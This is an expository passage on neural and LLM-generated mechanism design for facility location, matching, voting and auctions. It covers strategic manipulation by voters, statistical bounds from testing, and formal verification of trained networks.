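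Facility location is the problem of placing one or more facilities, such as clinics, on a line when each person wants one nearby. With one facility it is an election with single-peaked preferences. Moulin's generalised medians, which add fixed votes to the real ones, have a form that also allows some people to count more than others:

```
location  =  min over groups S of  max( rightmost peak in S, t(S) )
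```

The threshold *t*(*S*) must never rise when the group grows, and the empty group contributes only its threshold. On a line from 0 to 1 with three voters, setting *t* to 1 for groups of zero or one and to 0 for larger groups gives the ordinary median. A network can supply the thresholds if its design ensures that they never rise as voters join. For any profile, the computer has to consider only *n* + 1 groups, which are the leftmost 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* voters. Any other group with the same rightmost peak as one of these is smaller, so its threshold is at least as high.

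In 2018, Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes introduced MoulinNet, a network based on Moulin's rules, and a version of RegretNet for facility location. With one facility, restricting the network to generalised medians loses essentially nothing, since these are the truthful rules for single-peaked preferences. With several facilities, a designer can use a separate generalised median for each. A lie cannot bring any facility closer to the liar's true peak, so it cannot bring the nearest one closer either. But this method excludes any other truthful rules that may exist.

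*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two networks. With five people, one of whom counted five times as much as the others, MoulinNet matched a planner who knew everyone's true peak when placing one facility. With two facilities, its average cost was 0.0538, about 23 per cent above the planner's 0.0438. When all five people counted equally, a much simpler rule that puts the two facilities at fixed ranks among the peaks had a lower average cost (0.0840) than RegretNet (0.0850) or MoulinNet (0.1037). Fixed ranks are a special case of generalised medians, so MoulinNet's higher cost probably comes from its training, not from its restriction to generalised medians.

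### Rules written by a language model

Thach and colleagues also had a language model write rules for facility location as short Python programs. Their system, LLMMech, keeps a population of programs and repeatedly asks the model to combine or modify them. It scores each program by its average cost and adds 1 if the measured regret exceeds a threshold. Costs never exceed 1, so a program that fails the regret test ranks below one that passes. When progress stalls, a variant of the system has the model rewrite the instructions it is given.

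In the example with two facilities and one person who counts five times, the best program had a cost of 0.0524, slightly below MoulinNet's. It splits the people into a left half and a right half, and puts a facility at the weighted median of each. Its measured regret was zero. Thach and colleagues explain that it is truthful in the setting for which the system found it, but they give a counterexample with six people:

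| Peak | 0 | 1/13 | 10/13 | 11/13 | 12/13 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When everyone reports honestly, the facilities are at 1/13 and 12/13, so the third person is 2/13 from the nearest one. If this person instead reports a peak just above 11/13, they move into the right half, where their weight of 5 outweighs the other two. The second facility then goes to the reported point, which is slightly more than 1/13 from their true peak.

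The test for regret used 1,000 profiles with ten random lies per person, a far weaker search than RegretNet's. But the method produces a program short enough to read. Thach and colleagues found the flaw by reading the rule, which nobody could have done with a network's weights.

### Matching: trading stability for truthfulness

In two-sided matching, workers and firms rank each other, and a rule pairs them up. A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A rule is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. No rule can always be both stable and truthful. The standard stable rule is deferred acceptance, in which workers apply to firms in order of preference and each firm keeps the best applicant so far. It is truthful for workers but not for firms. Random serial dictatorship, in which participants choose partners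 one at a time in random order, is truthful but often produces unstable matchings.

Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, give an example of a firm that gains by lying under deferred acceptance:

| Worker | Ranking | Firm | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*1 | *f*2, *f*3, *f*1 | *f*1 | *w*1, *w*2, *w*3 |
| *w*2 | *f*2, *f*1, *f*3 | *f*2 | *w*2, *w*3, *w*1 |
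| *w*3 | *f*1, *f*3, *f*2 | *f*3 | *w*3, *w*1, *w*2 |

With honest rankings, firm *f*1 gets *w*3, its last choice. If it pretends that *w*3 is unacceptable, *w*3 applies to *f*3 instead and displaces *w*1, who then applies to *f*1. The firm ends up with its favourite worker.

To explore rules between the two standard ones, Ravindranath and colleagues trained networks for markets with four workers and four firms. The network outputs a probability of matching each pair, and the loss is λ times a measure of instability plus 1 − λ times regret. Because participants submit rankings, regret here is the most that any lie can raise a participant's probability of getting one of their top *k* partners, for any *k*. The market is small enough for the computer to try every false ranking, so it doesn't rely on a search that might miss the best lie and understate regret.

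With λ at 0, regret was close to zero and stability was poor. With high λ, the networks came close to deferred acceptance. At values in between, they did substantially better than a lottery between deferred acceptance and serial dictatorship. When participants' preferences had little in common, the networks were much more truthful than deferred acceptance and only slightly less stable. When most participants agreed on who was desirable, the networks were much more stable than serial dictatorship, with only slightly more regret. These results are averages over 204,800 simulated markets, and testing every possible lie becomes impractical in larger markets. For elections with up to about five candidates, a designer could plot the same trade-off for voting rules, with welfare in place of stability.

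Ravindranath and colleagues mention an earlier method by Narasimhan, Agarwal and Parkes (2016), who used support vector machines, a simpler learning method, to search within a fixed family of rules, the weighted polytope mechanisms. Using a fixed family can also guarantee truthfulness. *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) builds its rules on serial dictatorship, in which participants choose in turn and cannot gain by lying if their own reports do not affect the order. The rules are trained on examples of good matchings, accept any number of participants and use public information about them. Because they guarantee truthfulness, they cannot also guarantee a stable matching.

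| Design | Setting | Truthfulness | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | auctions | low average regret, as far as the search can tell | exact truthfulness |
| RochetNet | auctions with one bidder | exact | competition between bidders |
| Affine maximisers | auctions | exact | some of the best auctions |
| GemNet | auctions | exact | a little revenue, and much computing time |
| MoulinNet | facilities on a line | exact if preferences are single-peaked | rules other than generalised medians |
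| Serial dictatorship network | matching | exact | stability |

### Training a voting rule against strategic voters

None of the exact designs carries over to an ordinary election with three or more candidates, where the truthful rules are too few or too poor to be worth searching. Li and colleagues therefore aimed for a rule that elects good candidates even though some voters lie, rather than one that makes honesty each voter's best strategy.

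They used their voter–candidate graph network as the voting rule, and added a second network that chooses ballots for strategic voters. In these experiments, voters submit a score for each candidate instead of a ranking. The strategy network turns a voter's true utilities into scores, subject to a limit such as a fixed total or a fixed range, so that nobody can gain influence just by writing larger numbers. Its loss for voter *i* is minus the voter's expected utility:

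```
− ( sum over candidates c of p(c) · u(i, c) )
```

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the voting network gives to candidate *c*. While the strategy network learns, the voting network's weights stay fixed, and each voter's loss changes only that voter's own ballot. The voting network learns to maximise welfare, calculated from the voters' true utilities. In every election, each voter has a 20 per cent chance of being strategic, and the rest report their true utilities.

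The strategy network does the same job as RegretNet's search for false bids. RegretNet runs a new search on every profile, with full knowledge of the other bids, while the strategy network learns one general method of lying that uses whatever the voter knows. This is more realistic for voters who know little, but it is a weaker test of the rule.

Li and colleagues varied what the strategic voters know. In the private setting, they know only their own utilities. In the public setting, they know everybody's. In the results setting, they know how the election would turn out if everyone were honest. For each setting there were nine cases, combining three kinds of data (Dirichlet utilities, spatial elections and film ratings) with utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian welfare. The experiments compared three situations:

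- *Untrained rule*: the voting network has learned from honest votes only and then stays fixed, while the strategy network learns to exploit it.
- *Joint training*: both networks keep learning.
- *Frozen robust rule*: the voting network from joint training stays fixed, while the strategy network learns to exploit it.

| What strategic voters know | Joint training | Frozen robust rule |
|---|---|---|
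| Own utilities | high welfare | better than the untrained rule in all nine cases |
| Everybody's utilities | high welfare | resilient in six of nine cases |
| The honest result | high welfare | not robust |

Strategic voting lowered welfare in every setting, but strategic voters still gained from it. In the private setting, training them again after the rule was frozen gave them no further advantage. In the public setting, however, the frozen robust rule sometimes did worse than the rule trained without adversaries. Li and colleagues show welfare only as training curves, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

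The frozen rule is the important test for an election, because voters normally know the rule before they vote and it doesn't change while they work out how to use it. Li and colleagues point out that a designer might be able to adjust the rule after each election, which would resemble joint training. That is conceivable for a recommender system, but in a public election nobody would know in advance how the votes would count next time.

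The results setting also casts doubt on the success in the public setting. Anyone who knows all the utilities and the rule can calculate the honest result, so being told it adds no information in principle. Yet the frozen rule failed when the strategy network received the result, and mostly resisted misreporting when the network had to calculate the result from the utilities. The strategy network in the public setting was probably not good enough at finding lies, so the same rule might fail there too against a better manipulator.

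The evidence for resilience covers only one kind of manipulator. All strategic voters in a setting share the same network, which in the private setting has only 13,729 parameters. They always make up about a fifth of the electorate, and each pursues only their own utility, so the tests leave out parties and other organised groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists overfitting to the chosen kind of deviation as a typical failure, even when the search for lies is stronger. Li and colleagues also compare their network only with other versions of itself. A simple precaution, such as converting the scores to rankings and applying a known rule, might have protected welfare just as well.

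### How well known rules resist a trained manipulator

A much broader set of manipulators exists for known rules. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 networks, in 26 sizes, to cast a profitable false ballot under eight voting rules. Each election had between 5 and 21 voters, 3 to 6 candidates and a single manipulator. The network received the manipulator's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the honest ballots:

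- the number of first places for each candidate, or only the order of these numbers;
- the majority margin between each pair of candidates, only the order of the margins by size, or only who beats whom;
- the candidates who would win if everyone were honest.

The measure of success is the manipulator's average gain in expected utility, as a share of the difference in utility between their favorite and least favorite candidates. The *abc* voter whose false ballot turns *b*'s win under Borda into a tie with *a* gains one third of that difference if they value *a*, *b* and *c* at 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. Holliday and colleagues compared the networks with an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always submits the best possible one.

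Borda was easy to manipulate. Networks could do it with only the information of which candidate beats which head-to-head, and they could be smaller than those needed to manipulate Stable Voting. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, was also easy to manipulate. Overall, Maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules. Split Cycle drops the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. When voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks could not manipulate Maximin or Split Cycle profitably.

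The nine-voter election suggests why Maximin is harder to exploit. Maximin elects *a*, and the only voters who want a different result already rank *a* last, so they cannot lower *a*'s votes in any head-to-head comparison or raise *b*'s votes against *a*. Under Borda, moving *b* down a ballot hurts *b* even if the order of *a* and *b* stays the same, whereas Maximin scores each candidate only by its worst comparison.

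The ideal manipulator gained more from instant runoff than from some other rules, but the networks found few of these opportunities. Its resistance depends on what voters know and how well they can calculate. A manipulator who knew only the honest winners could get 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal gain, while the same information was almost useless against Maximin and Split Cycle. First-place counts, which resemble the results of a simple opinion poll, helped little with six candidates, except against Plurality.

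Stable Voting, which did best on average in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's comparison of axioms, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10. An even number of voters allows exact ties between pairs of candidates, where a single ballot has more influence. The networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Finding a useful lie under this rule is NP-hard as the number of candidates grows, but with up to six candidates the networks learned to gain by lying on two of the three kinds of simulated preferences.

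If a network fails to gain by misreporting, that shows only that this network, with this training, found no useful strategy. The ideal manipulator's gain is therefore the safer measure of the risk from well-informed voters. The results cover only one manipulator at a time, and Holliday and colleagues leave coalitions to future work.

The same procedure would work on learned rules, and some of them would probably do poorly. Boutilier and colleagues' theorem implies that, with rankings as input and independent utilities, a network trained to maximise the sum of utilities should end up close to a scoring rule. Holliday and colleagues found two scoring rules, Plurality and Borda, highly manipulable. A designer who worries more about strategic voters than about a small loss of welfare could use Maximin or Split Cycle, which need no training.

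## From test results to guarantees

After extra training, the copy of Copeland in *DeepVoting* had a participation loss of zero, to four decimal places, on 1,056 test profiles, although by Brandt and colleagues' theorem it must violate either participation or the Condorcet axiom somewhere. Both statements can be true because they differ in strength. A claim that a learned rule has some property can have one of four strengths:

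- *By construction*: the network's design guarantees the property on every profile, whatever the weights. Set networks are anonymous in this sense, and RochetNet is truthful.
- *Verified*: a computer has proved that one particular trained network has the property. The proof no longer holds if anyone changes the weights.
- *Statistical*: the property holds with high probability on profiles from one distribution.
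- *Observed*: the property held on the profiles that somebody tested.

The committee elections in *What Voting Rules Actually Do* illustrate the gap between the first and the last. The study tested each rule on 25,000 profiles per setting and distinguished violation rates of exactly zero from those that round to zero. The single transferable vote never violated solid coalitions in these tests, but the network trained on all 13 axioms violated every one of them at least once. Those axioms include strong unanimity, which requires that if all voters rank the same *k* candidates on top, those candidates win the *k* seats. The network occasionally violates it, while Borda never does.

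### What a clean test proves

Suppose a network violates an axiom on a share *p* of the profiles in some distribution. The probability that *N* independent profiles show no violation is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A clean test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every *p* for which this probability is below 0.05. The limit is

```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05     so     p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/N)  ≈  3/N
```

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,056 profiles the upper bound is 0.28 per cent. With 11 candidates and 44 voters there are (11!)⁴⁴ possible profiles, or about 3 × 10³³⁴, and impartial culture makes them all equally likely. A clean test would therefore still allow violations on roughly 8 × 10³³¹ profiles.

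The participation test does not establish even this much, because *DeepVoting* reports an average loss rather than a count of violations. An average that rounds to 0.0000 is below 0.00005, so the losses on all 1,056 profiles add up to less than 0.053. One profile could have a loss of 0.05, or hundreds could have tiny losses. If the experiments used the reversed formula that *DeepVoting* prints, they did not measure participation.

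To lower the bound to one in a million, a designer needs three million clean profiles. Testing each profile takes 45 runs of the network, one with everybody voting and one for each possible abstention. The network is small enough that a graphics processor can do all 135 million runs in minutes.

The bound also assumes that the designer tests only one network. *DeepVoting* trained 32 combinations of rule and embedding. If the bounds must hold for all 32 at once with 95 per cent confidence, the 3 in 3/*N* becomes 6.5, which gives 0.61 per cent for 1,056 profiles. A designer who tests 32 networks and presents the one with the fewest violations should quote this higher figure.

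### Voters who look for the bad case

The bound applies to profiles that arise by chance, but voters have reasons to look for violations. A single voter cannot create a profile where staying at home gives them a better result, but one who has a copy of the network and a good poll can recognise it. A party that directs many ballots can steer the election towards such a profile. The ballots then no longer come from the distribution that the designer sampled, so the bound does not cover them. Even at a rate of 0.28 per cent, a recommender system that holds a million elections a day could have 2,800 violations a day.

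Many tests also check each profile incompletely. With 44 voters, a computer can try every abstention, but Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested neutrality with 50 random renamings of the candidates. If only one of the 120 renamings of five candidates changes the result, 50 independent draws miss it about two times in three. In general, if a test detects a violation with probability *d* when the profile has one, a clean result shows only that

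```
p  ≤  3 / (N · d)
```

For example, a voter who ranks five candidates has 119 possible false ballots. If exactly one of them is profitable, ten random attempts find it with a probability *d* of about 0.084. A test on 1,000 profiles that finds no profitable ballot then gives a bound of 3.6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. In practice nobody knows *d*, and it can be close to zero. The search that made RegretFormer look nearly truthful missed almost all of its regret.

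### Tests on other electorates

A statistical claim also fails if the real electorate differs from the sample. *DeepVoting* trained its networks on impartial culture and tested them on five other kinds of data: impartial anonymous culture, where every tally is equally likely; the urn model, where voters tend to repeat earlier ballots; the Mallows model, where ballots are noisy copies of one ranking; single-peaked profiles; and 6,945 real profiles from PrefLib. The table shows how often the networks that received all three embeddings elected the right winner.

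| Test data | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Black's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 0.997 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 0.997 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.873 |
| Urn | 0.900 | 0.577 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.638 |
| Mallows | 0.942 | 0.491 | 0.998 | 0.914 | 0.534 |
| Single-peaked | 0.847 | 0.263 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| PrefLib | 0.911 | 0.400 | 0.977 | 0.829 | 0.433 |

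*DeepVoting* concludes from the loss that these networks generalise very effectively. For Borda, however, the loss rises from 0.028 to 0.109 on the PrefLib data, a larger change than it looks because the loss can hardly exceed 2/11, or 0.182. The accuracies show that the copy of Borda elects the wrong candidate in three out of five real elections.

The argument for training on impartial culture, that it generates every profile any other distribution can, holds only for impractically large samples. With 11 candidates and 44 voters, the chance that a random profile is single-peaked is below one in 10¹⁹⁴, and the networks were trained on only 100,000 profiles.

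The inputs probably explain much of the failure. Under impartial culture with 44 voters, the share who prefer one candidate to another is nearly always between 0.35 and 0.65. Real voters agree more, so the network receives shares close to 0 or 1, which were almost absent from its training data. The plain tournament contains only 0, ½ and 1 for any electorate, and networks that used it performed better on real votes. On PrefLib data, the copy of Borda given the plain tournament improved from 0.826 to 0.895, although this input omits information that Borda needs. The copy given the weighted tournament fell from 0.934 to 0.611.

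Anil and Bao report the opposite. Their networks copied all five classical rules better on real data than on the simulated elections they had trained on. The Set Transformer's accuracy for Copeland rose from 0.82 to 0.98 on a survey of sushi preferences and to 1.00 on film ratings and on rankings of puzzles. They suggest that their simulated elections were harder than most real ones. Size must be part of the reason, since the real elections had three, four or ten candidates and the simulated ones had up to 29. The roughly 246,000 real test elections are random subsets of voters from ten sets of film ratings, one sushi survey and four sets of puzzle rankings, so they amount to only about 15 observations of how the networks would treat a new electorate.

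Changing the number of voters also worsened the results, but by less. The Set Transformer's accuracy for Maximin fell from 0.83 with 2 to 49 voters to 0.77 with 50 to 99, and to 0.74 with 150 to 199, which is beyond the training range. In *DeepVoting*, the loss for Plurality rose from 0.001 with 44 voters to 0.058 with 199, about a third of the maximum. With 199 voters, one vote is 1/199 of the total instead of 1/44, so the leading candidates' vote shares can be closer than in any training election.

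Retraining on recent ballots would keep a network up to date, but it would also give voters a new incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes repeated auctions in which the seller adapts the rules to past bids, and bidders learn to bid in ways that make future rules favour them more. Voters could do the same with their ballots. Properties that hold by construction avoid these problems. For example, a set network is anonymous for any electorate, even if voters try to manipulate it.

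### From average regret to a limit on each auction

Dütting and colleagues' theorem about regret-trained auctions is a statistical guarantee, a generalisation bound of the form

```
average regret          average regret        a term for the       a term for bad
on new profiles    ≤    on the sample     +   network's size   +   luck in sampling
```

Both extra terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*L* for *L* training profiles. The theorem assumes that bidders' values are bounded, that the training profiles are independent draws from the distribution the auction will face, and that the regret on the sample is computed exactly, which a search for lies cannot ensure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that such results offer no protection if the assumed distribution is wrong.

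Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound for one trained network whose regret lies between 0 and 1. The average over *N* fresh profiles understates the true average by more than √(3/(2*N*)) at most 5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 profiles this margin is 0.012, more than ten times the regret reported for RegretNet. Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes 1.5 million profiles, though fewer are enough with sharper inequalities when regret varies little.

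A low average can also hide large individual values. Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024), in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, tested a version of RegretNet on 10,000 auctions with two bidders and three items. The average regret was 0.011, but the highest was 0.164, and the maximum kept rising as they tested more auctions. Their remedy is to reject auctions that seem likely to have high regret:

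1. Train a second network to predict the regret from the bids.
2. On several thousand fresh auctions, subtract the predicted regret from the actual regret.
3. Find the number *q* that about 99 per cent of these differences do not exceed.
4. Accept a new auction only if its predicted regret is at most the chosen limit minus *q*.

An accepted auction's regret can exceed the limit only if it is more than *q* above the prediction, which happens with a probability of at most 1 per cent. This holds even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions lead to more rejections. With a limit of 0.035, the rule accepted 94.4 per cent of auctions, and average revenue fell only from 1.41 to 1.38. No accepted auction had a regret above 0.032.

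The guarantee's 1 per cent is the chance that an auction is both accepted and over the limit, so if the rule accepted only one auction in ten, up to a tenth of the accepted ones could be over. A bidder whose honest bid would lead to rejection gets nothing by bidding honestly, and may gain by submitting a bid that the rule accepts. The calibration covers the regret of RegretNet alone, but bidders face RegretNet combined with the acceptance rule. Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if the distribution changes.

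They also claim that exact truthfulness greatly reduces revenue. In their comparison for two bidders and two items, the best exactly truthful auction earns 0.43 and theirs earns 0.92. But these two figures seem to come from different settings. The comparison lists 0.42 for selling each item separately in Myerson's optimal auction, while *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.833 for that auction with uniform values. The revenue lost to exact truthfulness is therefore probably far smaller than their comparison suggests.

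### Proving a property of a trained network

Verification replaces the search for lies with a proof that no better lie exists. Curry and colleagues translate the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Most units in the network compute a weighted sum *z* and output *x* = max(0, *z*). If *z* must lie between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, four linear constraints and an unknown *d* that is either 0 or 1 express this exactly:

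```
x ≥ 0      x ≥ z      x ≤ u · d      x ≤ z − l · (1 − d)
```

The constraints force *x* to equal *z* when *d* = 1 and 0 when *d* = 0. The solver then looks for the bid that gives one bidder the highest utility. It rules out whole regions of bids at a time until it has proved that no other bid is better.

The method required changes to RegretNet. Curry and colleagues replaced the softmax, which has no exact linear description, with a similar function that has one. RegretNet also computes each payment as a fraction of the reported value, so the solver has to multiply two unknowns, which slows it down. A variant that outputs payments directly was usually faster, but it sometimes charged bidders slightly more than their items were worth. The table shows results for this variant.

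| Bidders | Items | Average regret found by search | Average certified regret | Average time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | – | 0.021 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | – | 0.034 | 161 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | – | 0.024 | 72 seconds |

Across Curry and colleagues' networks for two items, the ordinary search found only about 50 to 85 per cent of the certified regret. A certificate is exact, but it covers only one bidder on one profile of true values. Curry and colleagues certified up to 1,000 random profiles, so their claim about the auction as a whole is still statistical. A few of these profiles had a regret of about 0.1. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) takes this skew as a sign that random sampling is a flawed way to study the worst case.

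*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) proves truthfulness for all bids at once, but for simpler auctions. Most of its experiments sell a single item, and an extension covers identical units when each bidder wants only one. For a single item, Myerson's theory reduces truthfulness to one condition, that a winner who raises their bid still wins. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have won. To check the condition, a solver treats all the bids as unknowns and searches for a profile where bidder *i* wins but would lose to bidder *j* after raising their bid. If it finds no such profile for any pair of bidders, and none where raising the winning bid leaves the item unsold, the auction is truthful on every profile.

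This works for two to five bidders with very small networks (two hidden layers of 20 units each). With two bidders, nearly every network passed after one training run, and with three to five, at least six runs in ten succeeded. When a network fails, the solver's counterexamples can be used as extra training data. As a last resort, the auctioneer can restore truthfulness by raising the winner's price to the highest bid at which that bidder would still have lost. Average revenue was between 0.26 and 0.87 per cent below an upper bound that no truthful auction can be sure of reaching. A version of RegretNet made truthful by the same method earned about 3 per cent less than the bound, and hand-designed auctions sometimes earned more.

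*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists certifying axioms for voting rules as an open problem. For small elections, a computer can do this by brute force. There are about 97 million possible tallies with three candidates and 100 voters, and about 93 million with four candidates and ten voters. A computer can run an anonymous network on all of them and prove or refute monotonicity for elections of that size. Larger elections would need an integer program, and the networks in *DeepVoting* are poorly suited to one. They have 680 hidden units, compared with 40 in Guo and colleagues' networks, and use a smooth function that the four constraints cannot represent exactly.

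### Explaining a learned rule

Even a verified network does not explain why a candidate lost. *Learning to Explain Voting Rules* (Kang et al., 2023) approximates a rule's behaviour with simpler models such as decision trees, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. A decision tree selects a winner through a short series of tests on the profile, such as whether some candidate beats all the others. It can show which features of the ballots matter most and reveal mistakes in training.

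A simple model of the network explains it only where the two agree. They are most likely to disagree in close elections, the ones where people demand an explanation. If the simple model agrees with the network almost everywhere and does as well on welfare or axioms, a designer might as well use it as the voting rule. This is realistic because, with rankings and independent utilities, the best rule for the sum of utilities is a scoring rule, which needs only one number for each place in the ranking.

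*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) studies how the internal features of a trained auction network represent the economic situation, and changes those features to see how allocations, payments and incentives respond. The method needs no retraining or special design, so it suits networks that are too large to verify. It is meant to complement formal certification, not replace it.

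### Recommender systems and public elections

*DeepVoting* argues that a less explainable rule can be acceptable in a recommender system, where the designer wants to optimise an objective and the rule has to run fast. This is reasonable because a bad film recommendation does little harm, and the company can measure user satisfaction and replace the rule the next day. *DeepVoting* also accepts that using a known rule directly may be better in many cases.

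Opaque rules can be defended in public elections too. If the authorities publish the weights, anyone with a computer can repeat the count. Few voters could carry out the fractional transfers in some versions of the single transferable vote, yet people accept its results. A network can also guarantee anonymity and neutrality, the forms of equal treatment that voters would probably insist on first.

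But being able to repeat a network's calculation does not mean that voters understand it. Voters under the single transferable vote can learn why their candidate lost, and they can debate the rule before adopting it. With a network, the important decisions are which training data and loss to use and how much weight to give each axiom, and few voters could judge these. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* asks who should make such choices and how others could contest them. Training also starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data may elect different candidates in a close election, and somebody has to choose which network to use.

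Opacity also favours people with expertise. Curry and colleagues note that some parents in Boston learned to manipulate the city's school assignment system while others did not, and that the city replaced it with a truthful one for fairness. A learned voting rule cannot be fully truthful, and a party with analysts could search a published network for advantageous ballots far more easily than an ordinary voter could. For a public election, these objections seem decisive as long as known rules such as Stable Voting perform about as well.

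Learned voting rules are still at the research stage. Anil and Bao, *DeepVoting* and *What Voting Rules Actually Do* all used simulated or archived ballots, and none reports an election that a network decided. In 2020 Curry and colleagues knew of no learned auction in actual use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes later work on online advertising auctions that stays close to familiar formats and learns only their parameters, partly for transparency. Learned aggregation is already in wide use in language model development, where it is less visible. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry loss apply a form of Borda count, often without having chosen that rule.
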